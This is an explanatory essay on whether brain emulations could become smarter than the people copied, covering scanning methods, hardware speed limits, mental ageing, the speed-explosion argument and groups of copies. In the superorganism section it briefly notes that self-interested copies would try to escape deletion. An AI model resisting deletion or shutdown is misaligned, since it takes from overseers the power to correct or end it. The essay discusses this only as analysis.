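# Could Brain Emulations Become Smarter Than the People They Were Copied From, and Would It Limit Science If They Could Not?

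## What is a brain emulation, and what would it mean for one to be smarter?

A brain emulation is a hypothetical computer model of a particular human brain, detailed enough to think and behave as that person does. Nobody has built one. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson describes a society in which such models, which he calls "ems", have become cheap enough to take over most human jobs. Most of the book concerns wages, cities and firms, but it also raises the question of how far science could advance if the workers doing it were copies of human minds.

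A reader put that question to Hanson in a question session on Reddit, part of which survives in Afflictor's undated blog post *A Few Places Will Let Ems Go Wild*. Hanson's list *Media about The Age of Em* has "Reddit Futurology" close to an entry for 2 June 2016, so the session probably took place around the book's publication that month. The reader granted that emulations could flood the labour market and could think faster than people because they run on computers. But they "will still only be as smart as the brains they were emulated from", so the reader asked whether science would remain "constrained by the upper limits of human intellect". Hanson replied that emulations would eventually find ways to make their brains smarter, but added, "I'm not sure that will make much difference." He gave no argument for either claim.

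### Scan, translate, run

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that grew out of a workshop at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gives the standard account of how to make an emulation. The process has three steps.

First, technicians scan a brain by preserving it chemically, cutting it into very thin slices and imaging each slice finely enough to show the thinnest nerve fibres and the junctions between cells (synapses). Most of the workshop's participants thought a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres would be enough. Next, software turns the images into a model by tracing each cell from slice to slice, finding the synapses, identifying the types of cell and estimating the numbers that determine how each cell responds to its inputs. Finally, a computer runs the model, updating the state of every neuron from moment to moment, while a simulated body and surroundings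 give the emulation things to see and do. In the Scientific American interview *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson lists much the same requirements: cheap computers, good enough scans, and a signal-processing model for every kind of brain cell.

Emulation is a stricter requirement than simulation. Sandberg and Bostrom write the state of a system at time *t* as x(t). A rule f turns the present state and the inputs I into the next state, x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and a second rule g produces the output, O(t) = g(x(t)). A simulation gives the same outputs as the original, within some tolerance, while an emulation also follows the same rule f, though its states may be labelled differently. Brains are noisy and probably chaotic, so no copy could track its original exactly for long. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise.

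*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might imitate the diarist's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely invent something plausible. An emulation would find the memory, or report that there was none.

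None of this requires knowing how a brain produces intelligence. A central hypothesis for Sandberg and Bostrom is that a complete inventory of the brain's parts and the local rules by which they affect one another should be enough. Similarly, a programmer can make an old computer game run on a new machine without knowing how to win it. They acknowledge that researchers still need some grasp of function to decide which data to collect and to test whether the model behaves properly. They also acknowledge that emulation depends on there being a level of detail, somewhere between atoms and whole brain regions, below which the fine structure stops mattering to what happens above. If the brain has no such level, emulation in this sense is infeasible.

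Copying a brain looks feasible because it would not require understanding how the brain works, but without that understanding, improving the copy looks hard. A laboratory could own a working copy of a great mathematician without knowing what makes her great. In Hanson's scenario, brains remain poorly understood, so nobody can usefully reorganise an emulation beyond "a limited set of tweaks", by which he means small adjustments that require no deep theory of the brain.

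### Where the technology stands

Complete wiring diagrams, called connectomes, exist only for small animals. Researchers have produced around ten for the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons. Models that combine its nervous system with a simulated body reproduce some of its basic behaviour. But the best recordings of its neural activity cover about half of its neurons, and only for minutes at a time.

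Researchers have also mapped the full connectome of the adult fruit fly, which has some 140,000 neurons. In 2024, a group at Berkeley fed simulated sugar signals into the taste neurons of a model based on this connectome, let the activity spread through the wiring, and compared the result with recordings from live flies (Schons, *Building Brains on a Computer*, 2026). The model matched the recordings reasonably well for feeding and grooming. But the group had silenced most of the virtual brain so that it would not interfere, and the model did not fly, court or learn. Schons, who led the 2025 report, compares this to modelling the flap of a bird's wing in constant wind.

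Researchers have densely mapped only fragments of mammalian brains. The largest piece from a mouse is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2 percent of the whole brain, with roughly 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses detected by software. Human proofreaders have checked only a small fraction of those neurons. A similar sample of human cortex is less than a millionth of a brain. It contains about 16,000 identified cells, of which Zanichelli and colleagues count 104 as fully proofread.

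In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated a network of 86 billion neurons, as many as in a human brain, on about 14,000 graphics processors at 1/120 of biological speed. The simulation tested computing capacity and was not close to a copy of any person's brain, because the team extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan that cannot resolve single cells and gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number.

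The main obstacle to emulating a human brain, then, is a lack of data. Mapping is quickly getting cheaper: the cost per neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on small animals. Schons calculates that it would have to fall to one cent before a billion dollars could pay for a human connectome. Recording neural activity is further behind. Optical methods can follow about a million cells at 20 samples a second, and recording a whole human brain at 200 samples a second would produce about 860,000 times as much data. Zanichelli and colleagues do not expect that gap to close in the foreseeable future. They propose inferring what each neuron does from its shape, connections and chemistry, but no one yet knows how to do that reliably. Most current models also leave out the chemical signals that modulate whole circuits, and nobody knows how many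 of these details matter.

Schons's optimistic date for the first human emulation is the late 2040s, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, if someone first emulates a fish larva or a fly. He says it could take 20 to 50 years longer. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also puts the goal a few decades away, but one of the institute's scientists helped write the 2025 report, so this is hardly an independent estimate.

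Schons also expects the first emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to pool data from many brains. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap likewise has one level for an emulation that behaves like a typical member of the species and a higher level for one that reproduces a particular individual, with most of that individual's memories and skills. Only an emulation of a particular individual has an original it could surpass.

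Hanson also assumed that emulations would arrive before other forms of human-level AI. Based on the pace of AI progress as he saw it in 2016, he expected the rest of the field to be "less than halfway to human level abilities" at that point, leaving a long period of high demand for emulated workers. This now looks unlikely. Even on Schons's optimistic date for emulation, other kinds of AI would have to stay below the halfway mark for another twenty years or so, and language models already do much of what Hanson expected only humans and emulations to do. People who write about emulation now tend to ask whether it could arrive in time to matter. The memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, which relies heavily on the 2025 report, opens with the question of when emulation could arrive relative to superintelligence. The order of arrival affects Hanson's predictions about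 the labour market, but not whether a copied mind can outgrow its original, so that question is unchanged since 2016.

### Three ways to be smarter

The Reddit reader distinguished speed from smartness. Bostrom, who co-wrote the roadmap, has elsewhere described three ways a mind or a system of minds might exceed a human being. It might be faster, having the same thoughts sooner. It might be collectively smarter, as when a group outperforms any of its members. Or a single mind might be smarter in quality, thinking better at the same speed.

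A mathematician might work on a proof for ten years, spending nine on approaches that fail and the tenth on the one that succeeds.

An emulation of her running at a speed-up of 1,000 would live 1,000 days for each calendar day, so it would finish the proof in under four days. It would think in the same way she did and try all the same failed approaches. The work would still take ten years of subjective time, which is the time the emulated mind experiences.

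Alternatively, someone could make a hundred copies, run them all at ordinary speed, and give each a different approach. If the right approach is among the hundred, the copy trying it finishes in about a year, even though no copy is faster or smarter than the original mathematician. Together, the copies work for up to a hundred subjective years to save nine calendar years, and most of that work goes into approaches that fail.

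Finally, suppose someone alters a single copy so that it thinks better. It runs at ordinary speed and works alone. Perhaps it sees within a week why the tempting approaches must fail, and it too has the proof in about a year. From outside, this looks the same as the success of the hundred copies. The only difference is in the subjective time, which here is one year in one mind.

All three routes produce the proof sooner, which is why discussions of "smarter" machines so easily shift from one sense of the word to another. The routes differ when the theorem is one the mathematician would never have proved. If she lacked only time, a speed-up would be enough. If she would have kept picking the wrong approaches until she died, running many copies of her may help. But if she could not have had the decisive idea in any number of lifetimes, running her faster or in greater numbers would still fail,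 and only an improvement in quality could help.

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), keeps speed apart from the rest by stipulation. He takes intelligence and speed to be conceptually independent, so that an increase in speed with no other relevant change does not count as an increase in intelligence. He needs the distinction because two arguments about runaway progress often travel together. In an "intelligence explosion", machines design cleverer machines, which design cleverer ones still. In a "speed explosion", designers of merely human ability double the speed of computers every two years of their own working time, and then run on the computers that they have built. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the next one year, the next six months, and the series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four. On paper, speed passes every finite limit within four years,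 although no designer in the story ever has a better idea than a human being could have had. (Physics would stop the process well short of infinity, as Chalmers points out.)

Leaving speed out of the definition of "smarter" is a stipulation. Ordinary usage is looser, since people call quick thinkers clever and many intelligence tests are timed. The stipulation is useful here because an emulation's speed depends on the hardware it runs on, while the quality of its thought depends on what is in the model.

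The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had drawn a similar line in *Technological Singularity* (1993). He imagined a prisoner locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly than he does. Over years of his own time, the prisoner would surely devise a way out. Vinge calls a human-equivalent mind run fast "weak superhumanity". "Strong superhumanity" is a mind better in kind. He concedes that it is hard to say precisely what that would be like, but he thinks the difference is profound and illustrates it with a dog's mind run at very high speed. He has no separate term for the hundred copies, though elsewhere in the essay he speculates that large computer networks and their users might together "wake up" as something superhuman.

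### Why test scores give out

An IQ score of, say, 250 would be almost meaningless for an altered emulation.

Psychologists have known since Charles Spearman's work in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. General intelligence, or *g*, is the statistical factor behind that tendency. An IQ score is meant to estimate how a person's *g* compares with other people's. The average score is 100, and one standard deviation (SD), the usual measure of spread, is 15 points. If scores follow the bell curve, about one person in 44 scores above 130 (two SDs above average), one in 740 above 145, and one in 32,000 above 160.

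These figures are ranks. A score of 160 indicates how rare a performance is, not an amount of something of which a person at 80 has half. At about 195, the expected number of people with a higher score drops to one in the whole living population. Beyond that, there is nobody left to rank against. In practice, the scale stops working at much lower scores, because test-makers calibrate their tests on samples of a few thousand people.

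A deeper limitation of the factor *g* is that it describes how abilities vary together across humans, whose brains share one general design. It is not a part of any single brain that an engineer could enlarge. A pocket calculator beats every human at arithmetic but cannot read a sentence, so the human pattern of correlations does not hold for every device that does mental work, and it need not hold for an altered emulation. Doubling the number of things an emulation could keep in mind at once might greatly improve its scores on some tests and leave others unchanged, and an average score would hide that difference.

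Tests also have ceilings, because the people who write the questions have to know the answers. Vinge guessed in 1993 that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test in existence, but nobody concluded that people with computers had superhuman minds.

Chalmers acknowledges that his argument depends on intelligence being a real property that can be compared across very different systems. He defines superintelligence as intelligence at least as far beyond the smartest human's as that human's is beyond a mouse's, and he grants that someone might deny that any single measure could support such a comparison.

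Emulations allow a more modest comparison that needs no universal scale. Researchers could copy a mind twice, alter one copy, and give both the same problems and the same subjective time. If the altered copy regularly solves problems the other cannot, and loses nothing elsewhere, it is qualitatively smarter than the original. Psychologists can never run this experiment on people because they have no identical mind to use as a control. The experiment would not measure how much smarter the altered copy is, or how it compares with a mind of some other design, but it would be enough to show whether emulations can do better than the brains they came from.

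### Two questions in one

The reader on Reddit combined the question of whether emulations can surpass their originals with the question of whether science needs them to. The reader worried that emulations are stuck at the human level and that science is therefore stuck too. Hanson replies that emulations can surpass their originals and that science doesn't need them to, though he is firmer on the first point than the second.

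The other pairings make sense too. Emulations might become far smarter in quality and greatly speed up science, which is roughly what believers in an intelligence explosion expect. Or emulations might never become smarter than their originals, and this might hardly limit science, because research is short of able people and working hours. Hanson expects employers to copy only the most productive people, so that copies of about a thousand people would do most of the paid work. A scientific workforce chosen this way would be far more able than today's, even if no emulation were smarter than its original.

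The two questions in this report's title depend on different evidence. Whether a copy can surpass its original depends on what limits a human brain and on what engineers can change in a model they do not understand. Whether science needs such minds depends on what holds research back now. A limit at human intelligence may matter a great deal if research is held back by a shortage of good ideas, but less if it is held back by the time clinical trials take, because a smarter emulation would still have to wait for patients' results.

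## How much faster could an emulation think, and what would speed alone give it?

The simplest way for an emulation to outdo its original is to run faster. Hardware limits how much faster it could run. How useful the extra speed would be depends on how long a human mind stays productive and what it is working on.

### Slow cells and fast circuits

Nerve cells are slow compared with electronics. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, according to AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, which reproduces a passage from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). A modern microprocessor runs at about two billion cycles a second. Signals travel along nerve fibres at up to 120 metres a second, while light travels at 300 million. Brains make up for this slowness by using billions of cells at once. Bostrom estimates that anything a brain does in under a second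 takes at most a hundred or so steps in sequence. An emulation would require an enormous number of small computations, but most could run at the same time, so adding processors should speed it up.

In *Scales*, a chapter of *The Age of Em*, Hanson estimates the possible speed-up in two ways, starting with how long signals take to travel. Signals in circuit boards move at about half the speed of light, which is between one million and 300 million times faster than signals in nerve fibres. If the hardware were the size of a brain, signal delays would therefore allow a speed-up of at least a million times.

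He then considers how long it would take to compute what each cell does. A real neuron takes at least 20 milliseconds to react, and the fastest circuits Hanson knew of could switch in 1.5 trillionths of a second. If a program needed 10,000 of those switching cycles to work out whether a neuron fires, it would finish in 15 billionths of a second, again about a million times faster than the cell.

Hanson assumes the figure of 10,000 cycles without an existing program to support it, arguing only that quite complex parallel programs can run in that many. The circuits are also far faster than the processors in ordinary computers. At two billion cycles a second, the same 10,000 cycles take 5 microseconds, and the speed-up falls to about 4,000. Hanson adds that the fastest circuits would be worth using only if energy and cooling were cheap enough. A good program running on a great many ordinary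 processors could therefore give a speed-up in the thousands, but a speed-up of a million needs a different kind of computer.

### What speed costs

Hanson claims that the cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed, up to at least a million times human speed. For example, suppose one processor updates 1,000 simulated neurons in turn. If 1,000 processors each update one neuron instead, the model runs 1,000 times faster and costs 1,000 times as much per hour of real time. An hour of subjective time therefore costs the same.

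This method runs out when there is nothing left to divide. After that, engineers have to use faster parts, which need more power and are harder to cool. In a post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson supposes that above the range where cost is proportional to speed, each 1 percent of extra speed adds more than 1 percent to the cost, and that this premium grows without limit as the speed-up approaches a maximum of perhaps a billion. At the slow end, an emulation needs less computing but just as much memory, so at some point slowing it further saves almost nothing. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* reports Hanson's estimate that this happens between a millionth and a hundred-trillionth of human speed.

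Even if hardware cost rises only in proportion to speed, a large speed-up can be expensive. If the hardware to run one emulation at human speed cost a million dollars, the hardware to run it 1,000 times faster would cost a billion dollars, and a million times faster would cost a trillion.

The claim also depends on the work dividing almost perfectly. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, brings in a rule from computer engineering called Amdahl's law. If a fraction f of a program can be shared out among n processors, the program runs faster by a factor of

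1 / ((1 − f) + f/n).

If 99.9 percent of a program's work can be split among processors, the program can never run more than 1,000 times faster, however many processors there are. To run half a million times faster on a million processors, all but about one millionth of its work must be split this way. Communication makes this difficult in a brain model, because neurons need each other's signals before they can go on, and the processors have to deliver those signals in time. Hanson is right that a brain is unusually well suited to being split up, but his range of a million assumes that communication adds almost no delay anywhere in that range, which he doesn't show.

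### Keeping close together

The faster emulations run, the closer together their hardware must be for them to talk without a noticeable lag. People start to notice a lag in conversation when it approaches their reaction time, which is about 0.1 second. At a speed-up of 1,000, that shrinks to 0.1 millisecond of calendar time. Light travels 30 kilometres in 0.1 millisecond, and the signal has to go out and back, so two emulations can talk comfortably only if they are within about 15 kilometres of each other. Hanson gives the same figure. (Optical fibre slows light by about a third, so 10 kilometres is more realistic.) That is still enough for emulations across a whole city to converse. At a speed-up of a million, the distance is 15 metres, so their hardware would need to be in one room.

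Talking to ordinary people would be impractical at either speed. If a person took a minute to answer a question, the emulation would wait almost 17 subjective hours at a speed-up of 1,000, and nearly two subjective years at a million.

The same arithmetic applies inside a single brain model. Neighbouring neurons typically exchange signals with a delay of about 1 millisecond. At a speed-up of a million, the hardware has 1 nanosecond, in which light travels 30 centimetres and an ordinary processor completes two cycles, hardly enough to do anything. At a billion, Hanson's suggested maximum, light travels only 0.3 millimetres in the time available. Long-range connections allow more time because they are slower in the brain. A fibre with a delay of 10 milliseconds could span 3 metres at a speed-up of a million. At that speed-up, the machine would have to keep neighbouring neurons close together,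 as the brain does, and could be at most a few metres across.

Such a small machine would be very hard to cool. A human brain uses about 20 watts. If an emulation used the same power at human speed, and its power use rose in proportion to its speed, it would need 20 kilowatts to run 1,000 times faster. To run a million times faster, it would need 20 megawatts, as much as a large data centre, in a space the size of a room. Hanson expects emulations to run on "reversible" hardware, which wastes far less energy but which nobody yet makes at scale. He also expects most emulations to run at around 1,000 times human speed, and physics doesn't seem to rule that out.

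### How fast simulations run now

*Constructive community race* (2025) describes a standard test of how fast engineers can simulate brain tissue. The test uses a model, published in 2014, of all the roughly 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses under about a square millimetre of cortical surface. Groups competed to run it on conventional processors, graphics processors, reprogrammable chips and "neuromorphic" hardware, which imitates the layout of nervous systems. They reached real time within a few years, and the best systems now run the model more than ten times faster than that. Both the time and the energy per synaptic event have fallen about a hundredfold.

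The latest record dates from October 2026. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (2026) reports a simulation that ran at 22.7 times real time on four IPUs, processors that keep their memory on the chip. At that speed, 15 minutes of brain activity takes 40 seconds to simulate. The previous record was about 10 percent slower. Updating the neurons took the smallest share of the running time, and the rest went on sorting, sending and delivering their signals. Amdahl's law predicts this difficulty, which appeared here in a model less than a millionth the size of a brain.

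Much smaller networks can run much faster. A group at Heidelberg University developed the BrainScaleS chips, which imitate neurons with analogue circuits rather than by calculation. The circuits' voltages rise and fall as a neuron's would, only faster. The second generation runs at about 1,000 times biological speed, but one chip holds only 512 neurons.

At the other extreme is the simulation with as many neurons as a human brain that researchers at Fudan University ran in 2024.

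| Model | Neurons | Hardware | Speed relative to life |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrainScaleS, second generation | 512 | One analogue chip | About 1,000 |
| Cortical microcircuit | About 77,000 | Four IPUs | 22.7 |
| Fudan whole-brain network | 86 billion | About 14,000 graphics processors | 1/120 |

The table covers three different models running on three different kinds of machine, so it shows only a rough pattern. Other published speeds are harder to compare with those in the table. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025) reports that a model of the fly brain ran between 3 and 350 times faster on Intel's neuromorphic chip than on Brian 2, a widely used simulation program. Those figures measure speed relative to another simulation rather than to a living fly.

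The Fudan network would have to run 120,000 times faster to reach Hanson's typical speed. Allowing for the synapses it lacked, the required speedup is around a million times, or twenty doublings. That would take 40 years if the performance of a machine of that size doubled every two years, and longer if faithful copies need more elaborate neurons than the simple ones in these models. The first emulations might well think more slowly than the people they were copied from.

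### Mental ageing

A faster emulation would also grow old sooner in calendar time. Hanson thinks that within a few subjective centuries an emulation would become too inflexible to compete with younger ones and would have to retire. On The Jim Rutt Show, a podcast, he put it at roughly one century. Two hundred subjective years would last 73 days at a speed-up of 1,000, and an hour and three quarters at a speed-up of a million.

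Vinge was more generous. He thought that a mind running a million times faster than its captors would probably "burn out in a few weeks of outside time". Three weeks at that speed is more than 57,000 subjective years. Later in the same essay, he suggested that a mind of fixed capacity would resemble "a repeating tape loop" after a few thousand years, but 3,000 years at that speed pass in 26 hours. These two remarks are hard to reconcile. Neither writer had data to go on, since nobody has lived much past 120.

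In *Why Does Software Rot?*, also on his blog, Hanson proposes that systems which adapt to one context tend to become fragile and harder to adapt to another. He sees this in brains, software, product designs, species and even single cells. He explains that every such system has an architecture and some content, which is whatever can be added or changed without disturbing the rest. The more content a system fits to its architecture, the harder the architecture becomes to change. A physicist who has spent forty years thinking in one formalism can easily add another result to it, but to switch formalisms she would have to rebuild most of what she knows.

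Hanson wrote that post in reply to the computer scientist Daniel Lemire. Lemire (2015), in *Would an artificial intelligence “grow old”?*, points out that human brains also suffer physical damage that software need not. They lose neurons, become inflamed and run short of hormones. He also denies that software decays as people revise it. The Linux operating system has over 20 million lines of code from more than 14,000 programmers, and he considers it thousands of times more flexible than the original. He credits modular design, which lets programmers change one part without changing the others, and he thinks brains are modular too. He expects older artificial minds to be better at most things than younger ones. Hanson replies that systems such as Linux last because their core architecture happens to suit a stable problem, and that people have to start again when the problem changes enough.

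Lemire's point about damage seems right to me, because some of the decline in elderly scientists is bodily, and the makers of an emulation could leave that part out. His example of Linux is less convincing. Linux stays flexible because thousands of people who can read the code keep reorganising it, and nobody could read the code of an emulated brain in that way. If Hanson is right, though, the age of retirement should vary with the work. A specialist in a field that never changes its basic ideas might go on for a very long time. "Retirement" also means losing to younger rivals, so an emulation with no rivals might still be useful at 300.

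Saved copies could get around this problem. Hanson estimates that emulations could afford to store a copy of themselves at least every five subjective minutes. When an emulation grows stale, its owners can instead run a copy saved during its best years. Sotala, drawing on work by Carl Shulman, describes treating tiredness the same way, by saving the mind when it is rested and motivated and returning to that version whenever it tires.

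The restarted copy remembers nothing that happened after the save. This hardly matters for an afternoon's routine work, but it might for a long problem. Suppose a problem needs 2,000 subjective years of work, and each copy starts at the age of 40 and works for 200 years. If every copy after the first spends 20 years studying its predecessors' notes, about a tenth of the effort goes into catching up. At a speed-up of 1,000, the project still takes little more than two calendar years. But notes preserve results and failed attempts better than they preserve a feel for the problem. Scientists also pass on their work through notes, but their successors are different people, whereas restarted copies would bring the same blind spots to the problem every time.

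### The speed explosion

Chalmers traces the speed explosion, in which designers run on the ever-faster computers they build, to a 1985 article by the artificial intelligence researcher Ray Solomonoff and quotes a short version that Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter quotes a longer passage, in which Yudkowsky first observes that computing speeds double every two years. He restates this as a doubling every two years of work, and then every two *subjective* years of work. Once the workers are machines, the last version gives the series of doublings that ends after four years.

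The whole argument depends on the restatements. Computing speeds did double about every two calendar years, but it doesn't follow that each doubling required two years of thinking. Some of that time went on building things, and Sotala accordingly has the explosion run only until it meets a bottleneck such as the time needed to make the computers. Even a small fixed delay greatly changes the result. If six months of each two-year cycle cannot be shortened, the first ten doublings take eight years instead of four, and the next ten take another five years instead of the day and a half in Yudkowsky's version.

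The argument also assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of thought. Suppose instead that each takes r times as much as the one before. Each doubling also makes the researchers twice as fast, so the calendar time per doubling changes by a factor of r/2. If r is less than 2, the doublings speed up. If r is exactly 2, they keep arriving every two years, and if r is more than 2, they slow down even though the researchers keep getting faster. In his version, Yudkowsky sets r at 1 without defending that choice. The historical trend alone can't show what r is, because the number of engineers was changing too.

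There is also less room for an explosion than the argument suggests. A million-fold speed-up over human thought is only about twenty doublings, and Hanson's maximum of a billion-fold is about thirty. Chalmers notes that Yudkowsky's 1996 essay, which predicted a singularity by 2021, is now labelled "obsolete", and that Yudkowsky does not endorse the argument from hardware trends in his later work.

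Hanson makes a more basic objection when he lists among "growth myths" the idea that fast emulations would greatly speed up the economy. If cost is proportional to speed, the hardware that runs one emulation at 1,000 times human speed could instead run 1,000 emulations at human speed, and the total amount of thinking would be the same. More or better hardware increases that total, whether its owners use it to run emulations faster or to run more of them. A feedback loop between researchers and computers is still possible on this view, but speed would not drive it.

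### What more time is good for

Speed might still be the better use of the hardware for some kinds of work. Hutter considers a thinker that speeds up while its surroundings do not. The world seems slower to it, so it can think for longer about each thing it observes, and its decisions should improve. But it also observes less for every hour of thought, and Hutter suspects there may be a limit to how much anyone can do with a limited amount of information.

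How much extra thinking time helps depends on the task. An attentive adult can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, and after that, thinking longer about a move doesn't help. In chess, nobody can search every line to the end, so there is nearly always something more to find. Hutter also describes computer procedures that give better answers the longer they run. Some can eventually reach the best possible answer on well-defined search or planning problems, but they usually level off before that on more realistic problems, where the program has to learn as it goes. We don't know which of these a human mind given a thousand years would resemble, since nobody can yet run the experiment.

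More time should help most when the information is already available and the thinker can recognise success. Proving theorems, finding faults in software and reading papers are good examples. At one paper an hour, eight hours a day, an emulation could read more than half a million papers in 200 subjective years, which would take 73 days at a speed-up of 1,000. No human researcher can read that much, and some discoveries may only require one person to have read the right two papers.

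Work that is hard to divide should benefit too. In his Overcoming Bias post on speeds, Hanson suggests that one very fast emulation might write all of a large, intricate piece of software, or fill a thousand management posts in the same firm. It would lose some efficiency by switching between tasks, and specialists might do some of them better, but it would not have to explain the design to colleagues or discover late that another team had understood it differently. Speed also helps in meeting deadlines. Sotala points out that even a 10 percent speed advantage is worth more than an extra month over a year, which could decide a race between otherwise equal rivals.

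Other work gains much less from speed. People can keep only four or five things in mind at once, and Bostrom suggests, in a passage quoted by AI Impacts, that a mind with more room might see relationships that humans have to work out laboriously. A fast emulation could work them out in very little calendar time, but that may not always be a substitute for seeing them. Thinking also doesn't produce new measurements. A mathematician might find a proof in a thousand subjective years, because she would recognize it once she had it. But a climatologist with two theories of the ice ages that fit every existing ice core equally well could think for just as long and still need another core to choose between them.

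## Could many copies together be smarter than any one of them?

An employer who can copy an emulation can run as many copies as there are computers for, and each copy starts with everything the original knew. Hanson wrote about the economic effects of this as early as 1994, in *If Uploads Come First*. His later work and Carl Shulman's describe several ways to get more out of a group of copies than out of the same number of ordinary people. But copies of one mind share its blind spots, so a thousand of them may be much less useful than a thousand different researchers of equal ability.

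### Train once, copy many times

A person takes two or three decades to become productive, and Sotala cites an average cost of $216,000 to $252,000 to raise a child in the United States. A copy of a trained emulation needs only hardware. If an employer spends 20 subjective years training one emulation and then makes a million copies, the training comes to about ten minutes per worker. So it would make sense to train that emulation far more thoroughly than anyone trains a person today.

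Copying also lets employers select twice, first among people to scan and then among copies of the same person. Hanson expects early scans to destroy the brain, so he thinks the first emulations would be copies of people at the peak of their careers, with younger and more adaptable people following later. Among copies of the same person, he suggests, employers would want trainees to vary a lot and workers to vary very little. They might train a hundred copies, each in a different way, and then staff the whole firm with copies of the best one.

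*Modest Superintelligences*, a 2012 post by Wei Dai on the forum LessWrong, takes this idea to an extreme. Dai imagines ten billion emulations of the mathematician John von Neumann, each running at ten times human speed. He also considers 100,000 biological clones of von Neumann, and the discussion below the post points to an advantage of emulation over cloning. Suppose von Neumann's ability was one in a billion, or six SDs above average, and genes account for half of the variation in ability. His clones would then average only three SDs above the mean, a level that about one person in 740 reaches. They would inherit his genes but not the luck and upbringing that also made him exceptional, whereas an emulation would keep the effects of all three.

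Dai guesses that 10,000 copies of the most intelligent person would achieve much more than the 10,000 most intelligent people. His evidence is that few people have a "known for" list on Wikipedia nearly as long as von Neumann's. This is weak evidence, because the length of such a list also depends on how many new fields were opening up during the person's career. One commenter asked why large groups of educated people are not already a superintelligence, and whether Dai was ignoring how hard it is to get them to work together. Another pointed out that more than 10,000 scientists and engineers had built the Large Hadron Collider, which no single person could have done, and was willing to call such groups weakly superintelligent.

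Many copies would exist only briefly. Hanson calls a copy a "spur" if an emulation makes it at the start of a working day and it ends or retires by the end of that day. He estimates that spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three, partly because they need no leisure, and expects them to do most of the work. The drawback, as with restarting a saved copy, is lost experience, because the original learns nothing from its spurs' work.

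### Superorganisms

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considers what copies could do as a superorganism, which he defines as a group of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for its shared aims.

Such a group could start a copy saved in a rested state for each short task, delete it afterward, and give the hardware to the next copy. If a job took longer than a copy could stay at its best, one copy would first learn what the job required. The group would then save that copy and run many short-lived workers from it. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. Copies that cared mainly about themselves would try to escape deletion.

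The same method could produce workers who can rely on one another. The group could put copies of one saved mind through long psychological tests and staged situations, and every later copy would start with the motives the tests revealed. Deleting each copy after a limited time would keep its values from drifting. Shulman argues that competition would favour such groups, because once wages had fallen to the cost of hardware, a lineage with even a modest productivity advantage could outbid the rest for computers.

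Trust matters for research because large groups of people waste a lot of effort. Sotala cites the economist Mancur Olson's argument that self-interested members of a large group tend to leave the work to others, since each person's contribution hardly affects the result. Copies with the same goals would have no reason to leave the work to others. They should also misunderstand each other less often, because they attach the same concepts to the same words.

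In October 2011 Hanson criticised the paper in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*. He argued that sharing values does not guarantee good coordination, and that organisms and firms have enforced shared values much better on small scales than on large ones. He thought that property rights, contracts and trade would deliver most of the gains Shulman described. An emulation could even agree to the terms of a copy's life, including when it would end, before making the copy. Hanson also suspected that pushing human minds further towards perfect loyalty would make them worse in some other way, such as less mentally agile, because humans have already evolved over a long time to work in loyal teams.

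His most important objection for science is that a group built from one saved mind may innovate less. Suppose one copy spends ten years learning statistics while another learns chemistry. There may be no easy way to combine the two into one mind with both sets of skills. If the group keeps only one version, it has to choose one that is fairly good at everything, and that version may be much worse at chemistry than the chemist.

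By 2016, Hanson's view included much of Shulman's. In *The Age of Em*, emulations regard the end of a spur as forgetting part of a day, and they trust copies of themselves more than people today trust their families or even identical twins. He and Shulman still differ over scale. Shulman thinks superorganisms could eventually make up most of the emulation population and might combine into a single world government, while Hanson expects organisations somewhat larger than today's.

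A research team needs much less than that. Its members only have to share results honestly and not hold back effort, and Hanson's arrangements would probably be enough for that. Merging what copies have learned would still be difficult under either arrangement.

Trust between copies can also do harm. Hanson calls all the copies of one person a clan. He expects nepotism within clans to be a worse problem than family nepotism is now, and to make professional experts less reliable. In scientific peer review, a referee who is a copy of the author would likely find the author's reasoning convincing for the same reasons the author did.

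### Trying a thousand times

Suppose each copy of a mathematician has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a certain problem in a working lifetime. The probability that 1,000 copies all fail is 0.999^1000, or about 0.37, so at least one succeeds about 63 percent of the time. With 3,000 copies, that rises to 95 percent. But if each copy has zero chance of solving the problem, adding more copies leaves the group's chance at zero.

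In practice, nobody would know at the start whether each copy's chance of success was small or zero. If the two possibilities seemed equally likely, a thousand copies would have about a 32 percent chance of success, and no number of copies could raise that above 50 percent. After 1,000 failures, the probability that the problem is within the mathematician's reach would drop from 50 percent to 27 percent, and after 5,000 it would be below 1 percent. Someone who had allowed for a chance as low as one in a million per copy would need far more failures before giving up.

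Extra attempts, like extra thinking time, help most when someone can recognise success. If the right answer is a theory that makes no new predictions for decades, the group might produce it and never notice.

### The cost of sameness

The least realistic assumption in this arithmetic is that the copies are independent. Copies of one person have the same memories up to the moment of copying, and the same tastes and habits of thought. If the original tended to dismiss an approach too early, most of the copies will too.

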